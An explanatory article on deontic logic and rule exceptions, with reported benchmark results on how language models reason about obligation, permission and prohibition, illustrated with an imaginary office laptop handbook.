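# Formal models of norms and training AI systems to follow arbitrary rule sets

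## Norms, rule sets and the basic logic of obligation

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Philosophers developed it in the twentieth century to study moral and legal reasoning, and computer scientists later adopted it to specify how software should behave. Its basic object is the norm, a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do, or about what counts as what. A rule set is a written collection of norms, such as a statute, a company policy or a library's house rules. Developers now give such rule sets to language models and expect the models to obey them.

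Here is a small one, from an imaginary office handbook:

1. Staff must not take a company laptop out of the building.
2. Rule 1 does not apply to staff whose manager has approved remote work in writing.
3. Anyone who breaks rule 1 must report it to the IT desk.
4. The report must reach the IT desk by noon on the next working day.

Suppose an employee takes her laptop home on Friday evening and on Saturday asks the office's AI assistant what she has to do. The assistant must first determine whether rule 1 applied to her. Rule 2 states an exception, a condition under which a norm does not apply. If her manager agreed by text message, the answer depends on whether a text message counts as "in writing". If nobody agreed, she has committed a violation (conduct contrary to a norm in force), and rule 3 now imposes an obligation she did not have on Friday morning. Rule 4 sets the deadline at noon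 on Monday, or noon on Tuesday if Monday is a public holiday. The handbook does not specify whether she must also bring the laptop back, whether she still owes a report after the deadline, or whether a prompt report clears her.

### Fixed and arbitrary rule sets

A developer can train a model on one set of rules until its conduct matches them. The model may never see the rules while it works. It needs only the right habits, and it can learn to refuse certain requests without learning to handle exceptions or deadlines in general. Training a rule-follower, a model that obeys whatever rule set it is given, is a different task, because the rules may be written after training ends. For example, one office might forbid staff to take their laptops home, while another requires them to do so every night so that burglars find none. A rule-follower has to give the same employee opposite advice in the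 two offices.

In *Deontic Logic* (1951, reprinted 1956), the founding paper of modern deontic logic, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright remarked that one moral code may forbid what another makes obligatory. He set aside the question of which duties people really have and looked only for what holds on formal grounds. Much the same abstraction suits a system that has to follow arbitrary rule sets. Little of the content of one handbook carries over to the next, but both may have exceptions that cancel prohibitions and breaches that bring new duties into force, and logicians have studied those patterns apart from any particular content.

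### Obligation, prohibition, permission and counting-as

The three central notions are interdefinable. Von Wright started from permission: an act is forbidden if it is not permissible, and obligatory if leaving it undone is forbidden. Theft is not permissible, hence forbidden; disobeying the law is forbidden, hence obeying it is obligatory. Most later writers start from obligation instead. With O for "it is obligatory that", P for "it is permissible that", F for "it is forbidden that" and ¬ for "not", the definitions are:

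- PA = ¬O¬A (A is permissible if its opposite is not obligatory)
- FA = O¬A (A is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces this scheme, or close variants of it, back to William of Ockham and finds it explicitly in Leibniz. The scheme leaves a middle class of acts that are neither obligatory nor forbidden. Von Wright's example is a smoking compartment, where a passenger may smoke or not smoke. In the office, taking a paper notebook home is in this class, since no rule mentions notebooks. This is only weak permission, which is the absence of a prohibition. Strong permission is stated explicitly by a norm and can override a prohibition.

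Norms that oblige, forbid or permit are regulative, while constitutive norms define what counts as what for a given institution. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, give the example that cars count as vehicles for an institution concerned with traffic, and they note that constitutive norms make it possible to conclude a contract, issue a fine or decree a divorce. The usual formula, "X counts as Y in context C", comes from the philosopher John Searle. A clause saying that text messages count as writing would be a constitutive norm, and the employee's whole case could depend on it even though it doesn't require anyone to do anything.

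Constitutive norms may well make up the larger share of a real rule set. In *Introduction*, a survey of the field, McNamara and Prakken observed that researchers on artificial intelligence and law had made surprisingly little use of deontic logic. They suggested that this may be because many legal concepts are purely definitional, such as "vehicle" or "nationality", or only half deontic, such as "negligent". Obligations might also be expressed as constitutive norms. Broersen and colleagues report a proposal by the logician Davide Grossi to rewrite "A is obligatory" as "not-A counts as a violation". Rule 1 would then become "taking a laptop out without written approval counts as a violation". On this view, an agent that can classify correctly has most of what it needs to know its duties, though it still has to choose its acts accordingly.

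### Standard deontic logic

The best-known formal system is standard deontic logic, or SDL. It borrows its machinery from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, which evaluates sentences across "possible worlds". A possible world is simply a complete way things might be. SDL assigns to each world a set of ideal alternatives: the worlds where everything goes as the norms in force at the first world say it should. Logicians require this set to contain at least one world. The truth conditions are then short:

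- OA is true at a world if A holds in *all* of its ideal alternatives.
- PA is true at a world if A holds in *at least one* of them.
- FA is true at a world if A holds in *none* of them.

If nobody takes an unapproved laptop out of the building in any ideal world, doing so is forbidden. If the employee eats lunch at her desk in some ideal worlds and in the canteen in others, both are permissible and neither is obligatory.

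Adding two axioms and one rule of inference to ordinary propositional logic yields exactly the sentences that are true in every such model. The arrow → means "if … then".

**Axiom K** is O(A → B) → (OA → OB). If it ought to be that an employee files a report, and it ought to be that the report has a date if the employee files it, then it ought to be that the report has a date.

**Axiom D**: OA → PA. If the employee must report the laptop, she may report it.

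Under the rule of **necessitation**, if A is a theorem of the logic, so is OA. For example, it ought to be that the laptop is in the building or not in the building.

K holds because if A is true in an ideal world and A implies B there, B is true there too. D holds only because the definition requires at least one ideal world. If A were both obligatory and forbidden, A and its negation would both be true in every ideal world. That is impossible in any world, so there would be no ideal worlds, which the definition rules out.

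Von Wright's own system applied O and P to types of act, such as theft or smoking, whereas SDL applies them to whole sentences. He accepted a version of K, on which if doing what we ought to do commits us to doing something else, we ought to do that too. He supported D by appealing to ordinary language, since people seem unwilling to call the same act both obligatory and forbidden. He departed from SDL in rejecting necessitation, because he found no logical reason why a tautologous act, one that an agent performs whatever she does, must be obligatory.

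Necessitation remains the least popular of the three. It makes the sentence "Nothing is obligatory" logically false, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why there should have been any obligations when the universe held no rational agents. Few logicians defend the rule on its merits; they keep it because it places SDL among the well-understood modal logics. The rule does little harm when applied to a handbook. Even a blank page would impose a duty to be either in the building or not in the building, but nobody can violate that duty.

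The encyclopedia describes standard deontic logic (SDL) as the most cited and studied system of deontic logic, while Broersen and colleagues call the label "standard" a misnomer because the field no longer treats the system as its standard. Both descriptions are fair, since SDL is the common starting point and logicians mostly describe newer systems by which parts of SDL those systems drop.

### Norms and constraints

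Whatever is necessarily true is true, but standard deontic logic (SDL) has no matching principle for obligation, because what is obligatory often does not happen. Von Wright made the converse point that we cannot infer from someone's performing an act whether the act is obligatory, permissible or forbidden.

Norms differ from constraints in that they can be violated without contradiction. If an engineer builds the office so that laptops cannot pass the door, "no laptop leaves" is a constraint, and a description on which a laptop has left contradicts it. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so such a description is useless. "No laptop may leave" is a norm, and it is compatible with a laptop's having left. In SDL, the norm O¬A is consistent with the fact A, where A means that a laptop leaves. The norm stays in force after a laptop leaves, which is why the leaving counts as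 a breach.

The logicians Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson built the possibility of violation into the definition of obligation. In Anderson's version, a symbol stands for "some norm has been violated", and "A is obligatory" means that, necessarily, if A fails, a violation has occurred. A can therefore be obligatory and still fail. Anderson also added an axiom that violation is not inevitable.

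Software designers have had practical reasons to want rules of this type. McNamara and Prakken mention a library database with the requirement that borrowers return books within three weeks. A database that enforced this as a constraint could not record an overdue book, which the librarian needs to know about. Similarly, they say that where users resent being forced into a fixed pattern of behaviour when accessing computer files, it can be better to state the policy as a norm and concentrate on detecting misconduct.

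Formal definitions can easily blur the distinction between what norms require and what actually happens. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, tried several definitions of a coherent set of norms. Under one, a set was coherent only if what it required was consistent with the facts. They found that this would make a set of norms incoherent whenever anyone broke one of them, so Adam's fall would prove a fault in God's commands.

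A rule-follower could make two mistakes here. It might reason from the rule to the facts and assume that the laptop is in the building because the handbook requires it to be. Or it might reason from the facts to the rule and conclude that rule 1 no longer applies because someone has ignored it. Both inferences are logically invalid, but how often trained models make them has to be measured.

### After a breach

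Standard deontic logic (SDL) can state that a violation has happened, but it can express very little about what should happen next, because it evaluates obligations only in ideal worlds. The office handbook example shows this problem.

Let T stand for "she takes the laptop out without approval" and R for "she reports having done so". Rule 1 makes T false in every ideal world. Now write rule 3 as O(T → R), meaning it ought to be that if she takes the laptop, she reports it. This is true simply because T is false in every ideal world, and in SDL's underlying logic an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. For the same reason, the formula stays true if we replace R with any other sentence. O(T → ¬R) is therefore also true, meaning it ought to be that if she takes the laptop, she doesn't report it. Written this way, rule 3 adds nothing to rule 1, and SDL doesn't distinguish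 the repair duty from its opposite.

The other obvious translation moves the O inside the conditional, giving T → OR, which says that if she takes the laptop, then it is obligatory that she report it. She did take it, so OR follows, which looks right. But OR means that R is true in every ideal world, and rule 1 still means that T is false in every ideal world, so the ideal employee leaves her laptop at the office and also reports having taken it home.

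Rule 3 states a contrary-to-duty obligation, a secondary duty that applies only when a primary duty has been violated. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm used a paradox built on such a duty to show that SDL has no satisfactory way to express it. Pigozzi and van der Torre identify the underlying limitation as SDL's sorting of worlds only into ideal and non-ideal, when many situations call for a trade-off between violations. In SDL, the world in which the employee reports by Monday noon and the world in which she sells the laptop on Sunday are both simply non-ideal. On Saturday she needed to know which non-ideal world to aim for. To answer that, a logic needs at least a ranking of worlds from better to worse, or some direct representation of the rules.

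### Can one norm follow from another?

All of this assumes that norms have logical consequences, and there is an old argument that they cannot. A conclusion follows from premises if it cannot be false while they are true. Commands such as "Close the door!" are neither true nor false, so they, and norms in general, seem unfit to be premises or conclusions. Yet people constantly reason with them. Hilpinen (2006), in *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions*, quotes an example that the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen gave in the 1930s: love your neighbor as yourself; love yourself; therefore, love your neighbor. This inference seems valid. The legal philosopher Alf Ross named the puzzle Jørgensen's dilemma.

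One response is to replace truth with a similar property that norms do have. In 1939, Albert Hofstadter and J. C. C. McKinsey proposed satisfaction. A command is satisfied if what it commands is the case. The more common response is to distinguish a norm from a statement about it. A traffic authority that issues the rule "You may park here for one hour" creates a permission, while a passer-by who says the same words reports a permission that already exists, and that report is true or false. On this view, deontic logic describes what holds according to a given normative system.

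The reply fits a rule-follower well. When the assistant tells the employee that she must report by noon on Monday, it is making a claim about the handbook, not creating a duty. The claim is correct or incorrect whether or not the handbook's rule is wise, so an examiner can mark the answer without having an opinion on the rule.

Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, two Argentine philosophers of law, objected that statements about norms do not obey the same logic as norms. A legislator can issue two incompatible norms by mistake. It is then true that the system requires A and that it requires not-A, so axiom D, read as a description of the system, is false. Hilpinen resists the conclusion that there are two logics. He holds that the authority and the passer-by express the same proposition, and that the authority's utterance makes it true. But the objection is hard to set aside for anyone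 who has to read real handbooks, because drafters do make such mistakes and an accurate reader should report both requirements.

The reply also doesn't explain how a set of norms produces obligations in a particular case. SDL represents only the obligations that result from norms, not the norms themselves, and Pigozzi and van der Torre consider this its most striking limitation. They prefer systems that start from the norms. In input/output logic, developed by David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre, a norm is a pair consisting of a condition and a requirement. Given the facts, the system derives the obligations whose conditions are met, a step logicians call detachment. Rule 3 becomes the pair (laptop taken in breach of rule 1, report to the IT desk), which yields nothing on Friday morning but a duty to report on Saturday.

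## Inferences from "must", "may" and "must not"

People rarely ask about a rule in its exact words. An office handbook might contain the sentence "Staff are not permitted to take laptops home", and an employee might ask whether she has to leave hers at the office. To answer, the model has to infer "must not" from "not permitted". Inferences like this need only one premise. Standard deontic logic (SDL) determines whether each one is valid, but ordinary speakers would give the opposite answer for some of them.

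### Where logic and ordinary judgement agree

Axiom D is the step from "must" to "may". It is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, so anyone who accepts it also has to accept that if an employee is not permitted to report a missing laptop, she is not required to report it.

Obligation and permission are also duals, which means that each turns into the other when a negation moves across it:

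- ¬OA is equivalent to P¬A. If she is not required to attend a meeting, she may stay away, and the reverse.
- ¬PA is equivalent to O¬A. If she is not permitted to take the laptop home, she must not take it, and the reverse.

In English, it is easy to miss whether "not" applies to the modal verb or to the act. "Must not" forbids an act, whereas "need not" means only that there is no duty to do it. "Staff may not attend" usually means that staff are forbidden to attend, but with the stress on "not" it can mean that they are allowed not to attend.

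Logicians and ordinary speakers also agree that "may" does not imply "must", "not required" does not imply "not permitted", and "may refrain" does not imply "must refrain". Each of these inferences would add a duty that no norm imposes.

### Ross's paradox

In 1941 Alf Ross pointed out an inference that is valid in SDL but that hardly anyone accepts, from "you must post this letter" to "you must post it or burn it". The formula is OA → O(A ∨ B), where ∨ means "or". It is valid because if you post the letter in every ideal world, then "you post it or burn it" is also true in every ideal world.

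The conclusion sounds wrong because "post it or burn it" sounds like a choice, so burning the letter seems to comply. A defender of SDL can reply that the new obligation is weaker than the old one and doesn't replace it. Burning the letter satisfies "post it or burn it" but still violates "post it". An agent goes wrong only if it keeps the conclusion and forgets the premise. This reply works as logic but less well as an account of advice, since a colleague who passed on only the weaker duty would have misled you.

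### Free choice permission

With permissions, SDL is too weak rather than too strong. If a host tells you that you may have tea or coffee, you conclude that you may have tea. This doesn't follow in SDL. If A is having tea and B is having coffee, P(A ∨ B) is true as long as you have tea or coffee in at least one ideal world, and you might have only coffee in every ideal world. Logicians call the inference from P(A ∨ B) to PA free choice permission.

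Adding it to SDL as an axiom would be a disaster, because SDL already accepts the step from PA to P(A ∨ B):

1. She may have tea.
2. Therefore she may have tea or empty the safe.
3. Therefore, by free choice, she may empty the safe.

So one permission would permit everything. A logician can block the argument at step 2, or can keep SDL and say that hearers infer free choice from the speaker's choice of words. For example, a host who had only coffee would not have mentioned tea. The second explanation fits the fact that the inference disappears if the host adds "but I forget which". Linguists and logicians have not settled on one account. The practical answer is clearer for a rule set. "Staff may store laptops in a locker or in the safe" can normally be read as permitting either place, since drafters don't normally write this when they mean only the safe.

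### Weak permission, strong permission and options

Part of the difficulty is that "may" has several senses. SDL defines P as ¬O¬, so it can express weak permission but not strong permission, which a norm states explicitly and which can work as an exception to a prohibition.

The duals hold by definition for weak permission. They can fail for strong permission, because the absence of a rule against taking notebooks home is not a rule that allows it. A model should therefore distinguish between the two when it answers "yes, you may". Whether silence in a rule set amounts to permission is a separate question.

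In conversation, "may" is often stronger than weak permission and means that you are free to do something or not do it. In symbols, such an option is PA ∧ P¬A, where ∧ means "and". For example, "You may take the train" normally suggests that you don't have to. On this reading, "must" does not imply "may", because an obligatory act is not optional. Mixing the two readings leads to a contradiction. If "must" implies "may", and "may" implies "may refrain", then you may refrain from anything you must do.

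### Scores on eleven inference patterns

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested these inferences on five language models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Phi-4. They wrote templates for eleven patterns and filled them with content that agreed with common sense, content that contradicted it (you have no obligation to care for your children), or made-up words. In each of the resulting 640 normative problems, the model had to decide whether a hypothesis followed from a premise.

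GPT-4o, the best performer, scored 84% overall with no examples in its prompt, 85% when told to think step by step, and 97% when the prompt contained one solved example of each pattern. Scores differed widely between patterns.

| Inference | In SDL | Answer key | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must → may | valid | follows | 57% | 82% |
| Not permitted → not required | valid | follows | 100% | 100% |
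| Not permitted → must not | valid | follows | 72% | 90% |
| Not required → may refrain | valid | follows | 97% | 97% |
| May refrain → not required | valid | follows | 100% | 100% |
| The three fallacies (each scored separately) | invalid | does not follow | 100% | 100% |
| May do A or B → may do A (free choice) | invalid | follows | 90% | 100% |
| May do A → may do A or B | valid | does not follow | 57% | 100% |
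| Must do A → must do A or B (Ross) | valid | does not follow | 40% | 100% |

The figures for the two patterns with "may do A or B" follow the paper's text. The paper's detailed results appear to swap them, because they show a perfect score for GPT-4o on a group of items that includes one of GPT-4o's published errors.

In the last three rows, the answer key follows ordinary judgement rather than SDL. Those rows account for 160 of the 640 problems, so a program that applied SDL perfectly would score 75%, well below GPT-4o. They also account for 56 of the 82 correct answers that GPT-4o gained from the examples. An example of Ross's inference marked "non-entailment" shows a model which convention the examiners use, and much of the rise to 97% came from adopting that convention. On the other 480 problems, GPT-4o improved only from 91% to 96%.

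All five models did better on items that agreed with common sense than on items that contradicted it. GPT-4o scored 94% on the first kind and 72% on the second. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Ross's inference, GPT-4o's weakest pattern, had no items of the common-sense type. On the eight patterns where SDL and the answer key agree, the gap is still ten points, 96% against 86%. The paper reports Phi-4 as an exception, but the model's scores on the separate patterns show that its two figures were swapped.

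The worst result was on the inference from "not permitted" to "must not". GPT-4o got every common-sense item right but fewer than half of those that contradicted common sense. When told to think step by step, it got none of the items that contradicted common sense right. This is a concern for training models to follow arbitrary rule sets, since some of the rules will look odd, such as an order to take laptops home every night.

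### How real is the error from "must" to "may"?

Ozeki and colleagues' main finding was that models often rejected the step from obligation to permission while accepting its contrapositive, which is a contradiction if taken at face value. Without examples, each of the five models did better on the contrapositive, where scores ranged from 82% to 100%, than on the step itself, where they ranged from 38% to 82%.

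The wording of the items gives some reason for doubt. The researchers expressed permission in five ways, including "you can choose to". One item started from a duty to look after your health, and models were supposed to infer that you can choose to do so. GPT-4o rejected this inference, explaining that the hypothesis makes the matter optional and the premise does not. Many careful readers would agree. The researchers also attributed the inconsistency partly to how the items express permission.

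The paper does not report scores for each wording, so it is unclear how many of the errors come from "can choose to". There were 60 items on this pattern, and if the five wordings were equally common, 12 of them used this phrase. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o made 11 errors on the pattern, so the phrase could account for all of them. Without examples it made 26, so at least 14 must have come from other wordings, such as "permitted" or "allowed".

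The reading of "may" as an option could also explain the remaining errors, and it removes much of the contradiction. "You are allowed to report it" suggests that you needn't, whereas "You are not allowed to report it" only forbids reporting it. A reader who understands the sentences this way can reject the step from "must" to "may" and accept its contrapositive without using any single sense of "may" inconsistently. The study's comparison with words for certainty and possibility supports this explanation. GPT-4o scored 92% on inferences such as "it is established that the climate is changing, so there is a chance that it is", against 57% on inferences of the same logical form about permission. Its errors evidently came from the words for permission rather than the logical form.

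### Reasoning models and newer results

GPT-4o and its contemporaries are now two years old, so their scores are dated. Later studies cover newer models, but none discussed here tested the leading models of late 2026.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, dealt with the disputed answer key by giving every item two labels, one for formal validity and one for everyday acceptability. They wrote 200 items on ten patterns and tested seven open-weight models. Four were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The other three were ordinary models, tested both with and without an instruction to think step by step. The figures are the shares of everyday answers, averaged over the models in each group:

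| Inference | Everyday answer | Reasoning models | Ordinary models, step by step | Ordinary models, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must do A → must do A or B (Ross) | no | 13% | 50% | 3% |
| May do A or B → may do A (free choice) | yes | 36% | 80% | 95% |
| May → may refrain | yes | 16% | 38% | 53% |

Reasoning models mostly followed textbook logic rather than everyday judgement. On free choice, they agreed with ordinary speakers only about a third of the time, whereas GPT-4o had agreed nine times out of ten. The reasoning models made no errors on four control patterns where logic and everyday judgement give the same answer, so their free choice answers reflect a preference for the logical standard rather than a general weakness in reasoning.

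Instructions could shift that preference. The researchers scored each model by subtracting its share of everyday answers from its share of formal ones across six disputed patterns, three of them about obligation or permission. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored +0.75 with no guidance, +0.97 when told to use strict formal logic, and about zero when told to consider what people would naturally infer. The reasoning version of Qwen3 went from +0.45 to −0.52 under the everyday instruction. A developer can therefore specify which reading a rule set calls for, though models adopt the everyday reading less fully than the formal one. The researchers took the everyday labels from the literature in logic and linguistics and have not yet checked them against human judgements at scale.

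*Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) tests the most recent models. Andrieu and Sileo posed each problem twice with the same premises and conclusion, changing one stated condition on the worlds so that the correct answer flipped. A model got credit only if it answered both versions correctly. The set of 400 pairs varied five conditions, including the one behind axiom D, which requires every world to have at least one ideal alternative. In SDL, whether "must" implies "may" depends on this requirement.

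When answering directly, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 6% of those pairs right, two GPT-5.6 models got 18% and 31%, and Claude Sonnet 5 got 71%. A program that read only the condition and ignored the formula would have got 60%. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose to 93% with its reasoning mode on, which shows that a model's failure to apply a stated logic can largely disappear when it has time to reason. The scores do not show how these models handle duties, because the items concerned alarms and signals at "accessible worlds" and the scores pool all five conditions.

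When Andrieu and Sileo left the conditions out, the models' answers best fitted familiar logics such as K or T. T would be a bad default for norms because it does not allow for violations. *ModalBench*, a 2026 benchmark of 1,500 problems in five modal systems, including the deontic system D, found a similar pattern. Its three models applied a principle of the strong system S5 (whatever is possible is necessarily possible) up to 56 percentage points too often in the weak system K, where it does not hold. With step-by-step prompts, the models scored 73–91% overall, and two of the three did better in plain English than in symbols. The strongest reached 95.9% with no special prompting. The S5 error would matter little in reading handbooks, which seldom requires knowing whether a permission is itself obligatory.

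### Recognising obligations and looking for violations

All of these tests give the model a sentence that already contains "must" or "may". In a real rule set, the model also has to notice which sentences impose duties. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested whether models do this by looking for keywords. They took 445 everyday sentences that expressed no obligation, added words such as "must" or "should", and asked models whether each sentence was deontic. GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers rose from 2% to 98%. The effect was similar across models and keywords, at 86% for "must" and 79% for "should".

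It is debatable whether this is an error. "You must carry an umbrella" is deontic in form, whether or not there is a moral reason to carry one. Inside a rule set, a "must" normally creates a duty because the drafter wrote it, and a model that followed rules only when they had independent moral grounds would be a poor rule-follower. The small gap between "must" and "should" is more troubling, since many technical standards use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. When Park and colleagues asked the stricter question of whether a sentence demands compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models answered "no" for nearly all the everyday sentences, with or without the keyword. In a separate trial, giving GPT-4o two positive and two negative examples cut its "yes" rate on sentences with keywords from 62% to 6%.

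The reverse mistake, missing a duty stated without a modal word, has had less attention. The researchers also asked people and GPT-4o to rate such sentences from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), including one about a father updating his children's emergency contacts at school. People gave an average rating of 3.11 and GPT-4o gave 0.30. Drafters often write duties this way ("Visitors wear badges at all times"), so a model that relied on keywords would miss them.

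In another trial, the researchers described 110 situations in which someone could not fulfil an obligation and asked whether compliance was still mandatory. Adding "must" to the original obligation changed the answers little, and in no consistent direction. A word that dominates a model's answer to "is this an obligation?" may therefore have much less influence when the model applies the rule to a case.

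*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to applying rules, the Wason selection task, which is a classic test from psychology. Given the rule "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", a subject sees four cards, each showing one half of a case: blood, no blood, gloves, no gloves. The subject must turn over only the cards that could reveal a violation, which are "blood" and "no gloves". Fewer than one person in ten solves the abstract version with letters and numbers, but people do much better with rules about conduct.

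All nine open-weight models also did better on deontic rules than on descriptive ones, by 5 to 41 percentage points, on 80 problems of each kind. Without examples, gpt-oss-120b solved every deontic problem, and Qwen3-32B solved 99%. Smaller models tended to pick cards that repeated words from the rule and to overlook negations. For example, when told that a guard is obliged to unlock the door when it is sunny, gpt-oss-20b checked the guard who was unlocking it and ignored the one who was leaving. The descriptive rules joined unrelated things, such as multiples of three and musical instruments, so the deontic advantage may come as much from sensible content as from the word "must". The researchers left out rules of permission because nobody can violate a permission by not using it, so no card would have been worth turning. The test therefore could not detect a model that mistook permissions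 for duties.

### Which errors would change what a model does?

These studies scored answers to questions. None of them tested how a model acts while doing a task under a rule set, so the conclusions here about conduct are predictions.

Ross's inference, from "post the letter" to "post it or burn it", should be the least harmful. A model that accepts it still has "post the letter" in its prompt, and burning the letter would still break that rule. Rejecting the inference from "must" to "may" should rarely matter either, because a model with a rule that it must file a report will file it anyway. An exception would be a system in which a separate checker tests whether the rules permit each planned action. If the checker classed required actions as not permitted, it would block them.

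Rejecting free choice would do more damage. If a rule allows an employee to store her laptop in the locker or the safe, and she asks whether she may use the locker, she should be told "yes". A model that gave the textbook answer would refuse her something the rule plainly grants, and the 2026 figures show that reasoning models are more prone to this mistake than the ordinary models they replace. The fallacy of inferring "must refrain" from "may refrain" would also make a model too strict. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o never committed it, but without examples Llama-3.3-70B did so on 30% of items and Phi-4 on 33%.

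Errors that remove a duty are worse. One is failing to infer "must not" from "not permitted", though a model might well obey the original wording without that inference. Another is reading every "may" as "may or may not". Suppose one rule allows all staff to take laptops home, and another requires remote workers to do so every evening. These rules don't conflict. But a model that inferred "you needn't" from the general permission could tell a remote worker to leave her laptop at the office, and she would break the second rule by following that advice.

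## Exceptions and priorities between rules

The tests described so far were mostly about what follows from a single sentence. In a handbook, the answer usually depends on several rules, because one rule can cancel another.

### How a new fact removes a duty

If we know only that the employee carried her laptop home on Friday, we conclude that she broke rule 1. If she then produces a signed approval from her manager, rule 2 exempts her and she doesn't have to file a report with the IT desk. This one additional fact removes an obligation without any change to the handbook, whereas a violation would leave the obligation in force.

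Classical logic cannot express this kind of exception because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. If rule 1 and Friday's facts prove that she had to leave the laptop in the building, they still prove it after the approval is added as a premise. Giving rule 2 the opposite conclusion doesn't help, because the premises then contradict each other.

Traffic law has the same pattern. Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent (2025), in *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, use a simplified Austrian example: vehicles longer than 12 metres may not be driven, but a vehicle may exceed the limit by up to 500 millimetres if aerodynamic devices account for the excess. A driver who learns that his lorry is 12.3 metres long is prohibited from driving it, but the prohibition lifts when he learns that the last 30 centimetres are an air deflector. Piazza and Sabatini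 (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, cite a much older case from Plato's *Republic*: you ought to return what you have borrowed, but perhaps not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad.

A drafter could stay within classical logic by writing the exception into the rule: "Staff without written approval must not take a laptop out." This works for one exception, but with twenty, the drafter has to rewrite rule 1 every time somebody adds another elsewhere in the handbook. The reader also has to prove that no approval exists and that no other exception applies before deriving the ban, but most descriptions of a case don't mention the exceptions that are absent.

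People assume that an ordinary rule applies until they learn of an exception. Default logic formalizes this with rules that have a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. The conclusion follows if the prerequisite is provable and the justification can't be proved false. Piazza and Sabatini apply the idea to the norm that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing scripture) unless it is night. They attach to the rule the condition that "it is night" must not follow from the known facts. A reasoner who doesn't know the time can therefore conclude that the duty holds, but must withdraw that conclusion on learning that it is night.

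### Defeasible deontic logic as a procedure

Defeasible logic handles exceptions with a small set of parts and a fixed procedure. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, illustrate the parts with a cat:

- **Facts:** Sylvester is a cat.
- **Strict rules**, which have no exceptions: every cat is a mammal.
- **Defeasible rules**, which hold unless something defeats them: cats typically eat birds.
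- **Defeaters**, which can block a conclusion but never establish one: a cat that has just fed might not eat birds.
- **A superiority relation**, which ranks rules with opposite conclusions: "domestic cats typically don't eat birds" beats "cats typically eat birds".

Defeasible deontic logic adds obligations and permissions to these parts. To decide whether a conclusion holds, a program works as follows:

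1. If the conclusion follows from facts and strict rules alone, accept it. If its opposite does, reject it.
2. Otherwise, look for an applicable rule that supports the conclusion. A rule is applicable when the program has already proved every one of its conditions.
3. Go through all the rules for the opposite conclusion, including defeaters. For each one, either show that a condition fails or find an applicable rule on the conclusion's side that ranks above it.
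4. Accept the conclusion if steps 2 and 3 both succeed, and reject it if either of them fails.

A condition fails when the same procedure has rejected it, so the program treats a rule as inapplicable when information the rule needs is missing. If nobody mentions an approval, for example, the program doesn't apply rule 2. Rejecting a conclusion is weaker than proving its opposite. A program that cannot prove "she must leave the laptop" has not shown that she must take it.

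According to Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, a program can compute the procedure's conclusions in linear time, so doubling the size of the rule set roughly doubles the work. Neufeld's example is a pair of traffic rules. Drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right at one if it is safe. The prohibition becomes a defeasible rule and the permission becomes a defeater. A program also needs two things that human readers supply without noticing. The first is a constitutive norm that turning right counts as proceeding, since otherwise nothing connects the permission to the prohibition. The second is some account of "safe", for instance that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

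### An exception to an exception

The office handbook could have a fifth rule: "A laptop that holds customer records must not leave the building, even with approval under rule 2." We write B for "she must leave the laptop in the building". Rule 1 becomes a defeasible rule that supports B for any company laptop. Rule 2 becomes a defeater against B that applies when there is written approval. Rule 5 is another defeasible rule for B. It applies when the laptop holds customer records, and it ranks above rule 2.

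| Known facts | Rules for B that apply | Rule 2 | Must she leave it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company laptop | 1 | Not applicable | Yes |
| Company laptop, approval | 1 | Applicable and unbeaten | No |
| Company laptop, approval, customer records | 1 and 5 | Applicable but beaten by rule 5 | Yes |

The answer changes twice as facts accumulate. This pattern can continue to any depth, and *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) says that defeasible rules and defeaters naturally represent exceptions, exceptions to exceptions "and so forth".

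A further layer of exceptions is easy to formalise incorrectly. Suppose rule 6 reads "Rule 5 does not apply to encrypted laptops." A programmer might write it as a defeater against B whose only condition is encryption. An employee with an encrypted laptop and no approval would then be free to take it home, because the defeater blocks rule 1 as well as rule 5. Rule 6 was meant to restore the effect of the manager's approval, so the defeater must also require approval. A language model could make the same mistake by reading rule 6 as general permission to take encrypted laptops home, though this is a prediction.

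The reason a duty is absent can also matter. *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning* (Governatori and Mullins, 2019) gives a tax example. Anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a 12-month period must pay Italian tax on worldwide income. Citizens of countries that have a tax treaty with Italy are exempt if they keep their fiscal residence at home. Anyone who is exempt for a different reason and chooses not to pay must declare where they do pay. Neither an exempt treaty citizen who stays for 200 days nor a visitor who stays for 100 owes Italian tax. The treaty citizen has a strong permission not to pay, because an explicit exception overrides the duty. The visitor has a weak permission, because the duty never arose, and so must file the declaration if they choose not to pay. A model that reported only "no tax due" for both would miss this difference.

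### Which rule wins

The procedure takes the superiority relation as given. Sometimes the drafter specifies it, as in rule 5 with the words "even with approval under rule 2". When the text doesn't specify it, lawyers use three old principles. Under *lex superior*, the norm from the higher authority prevails, so federal law overrides state law. Under *lex posterior*, the later norm prevails, and under *lex specialis*, the more specific one does.

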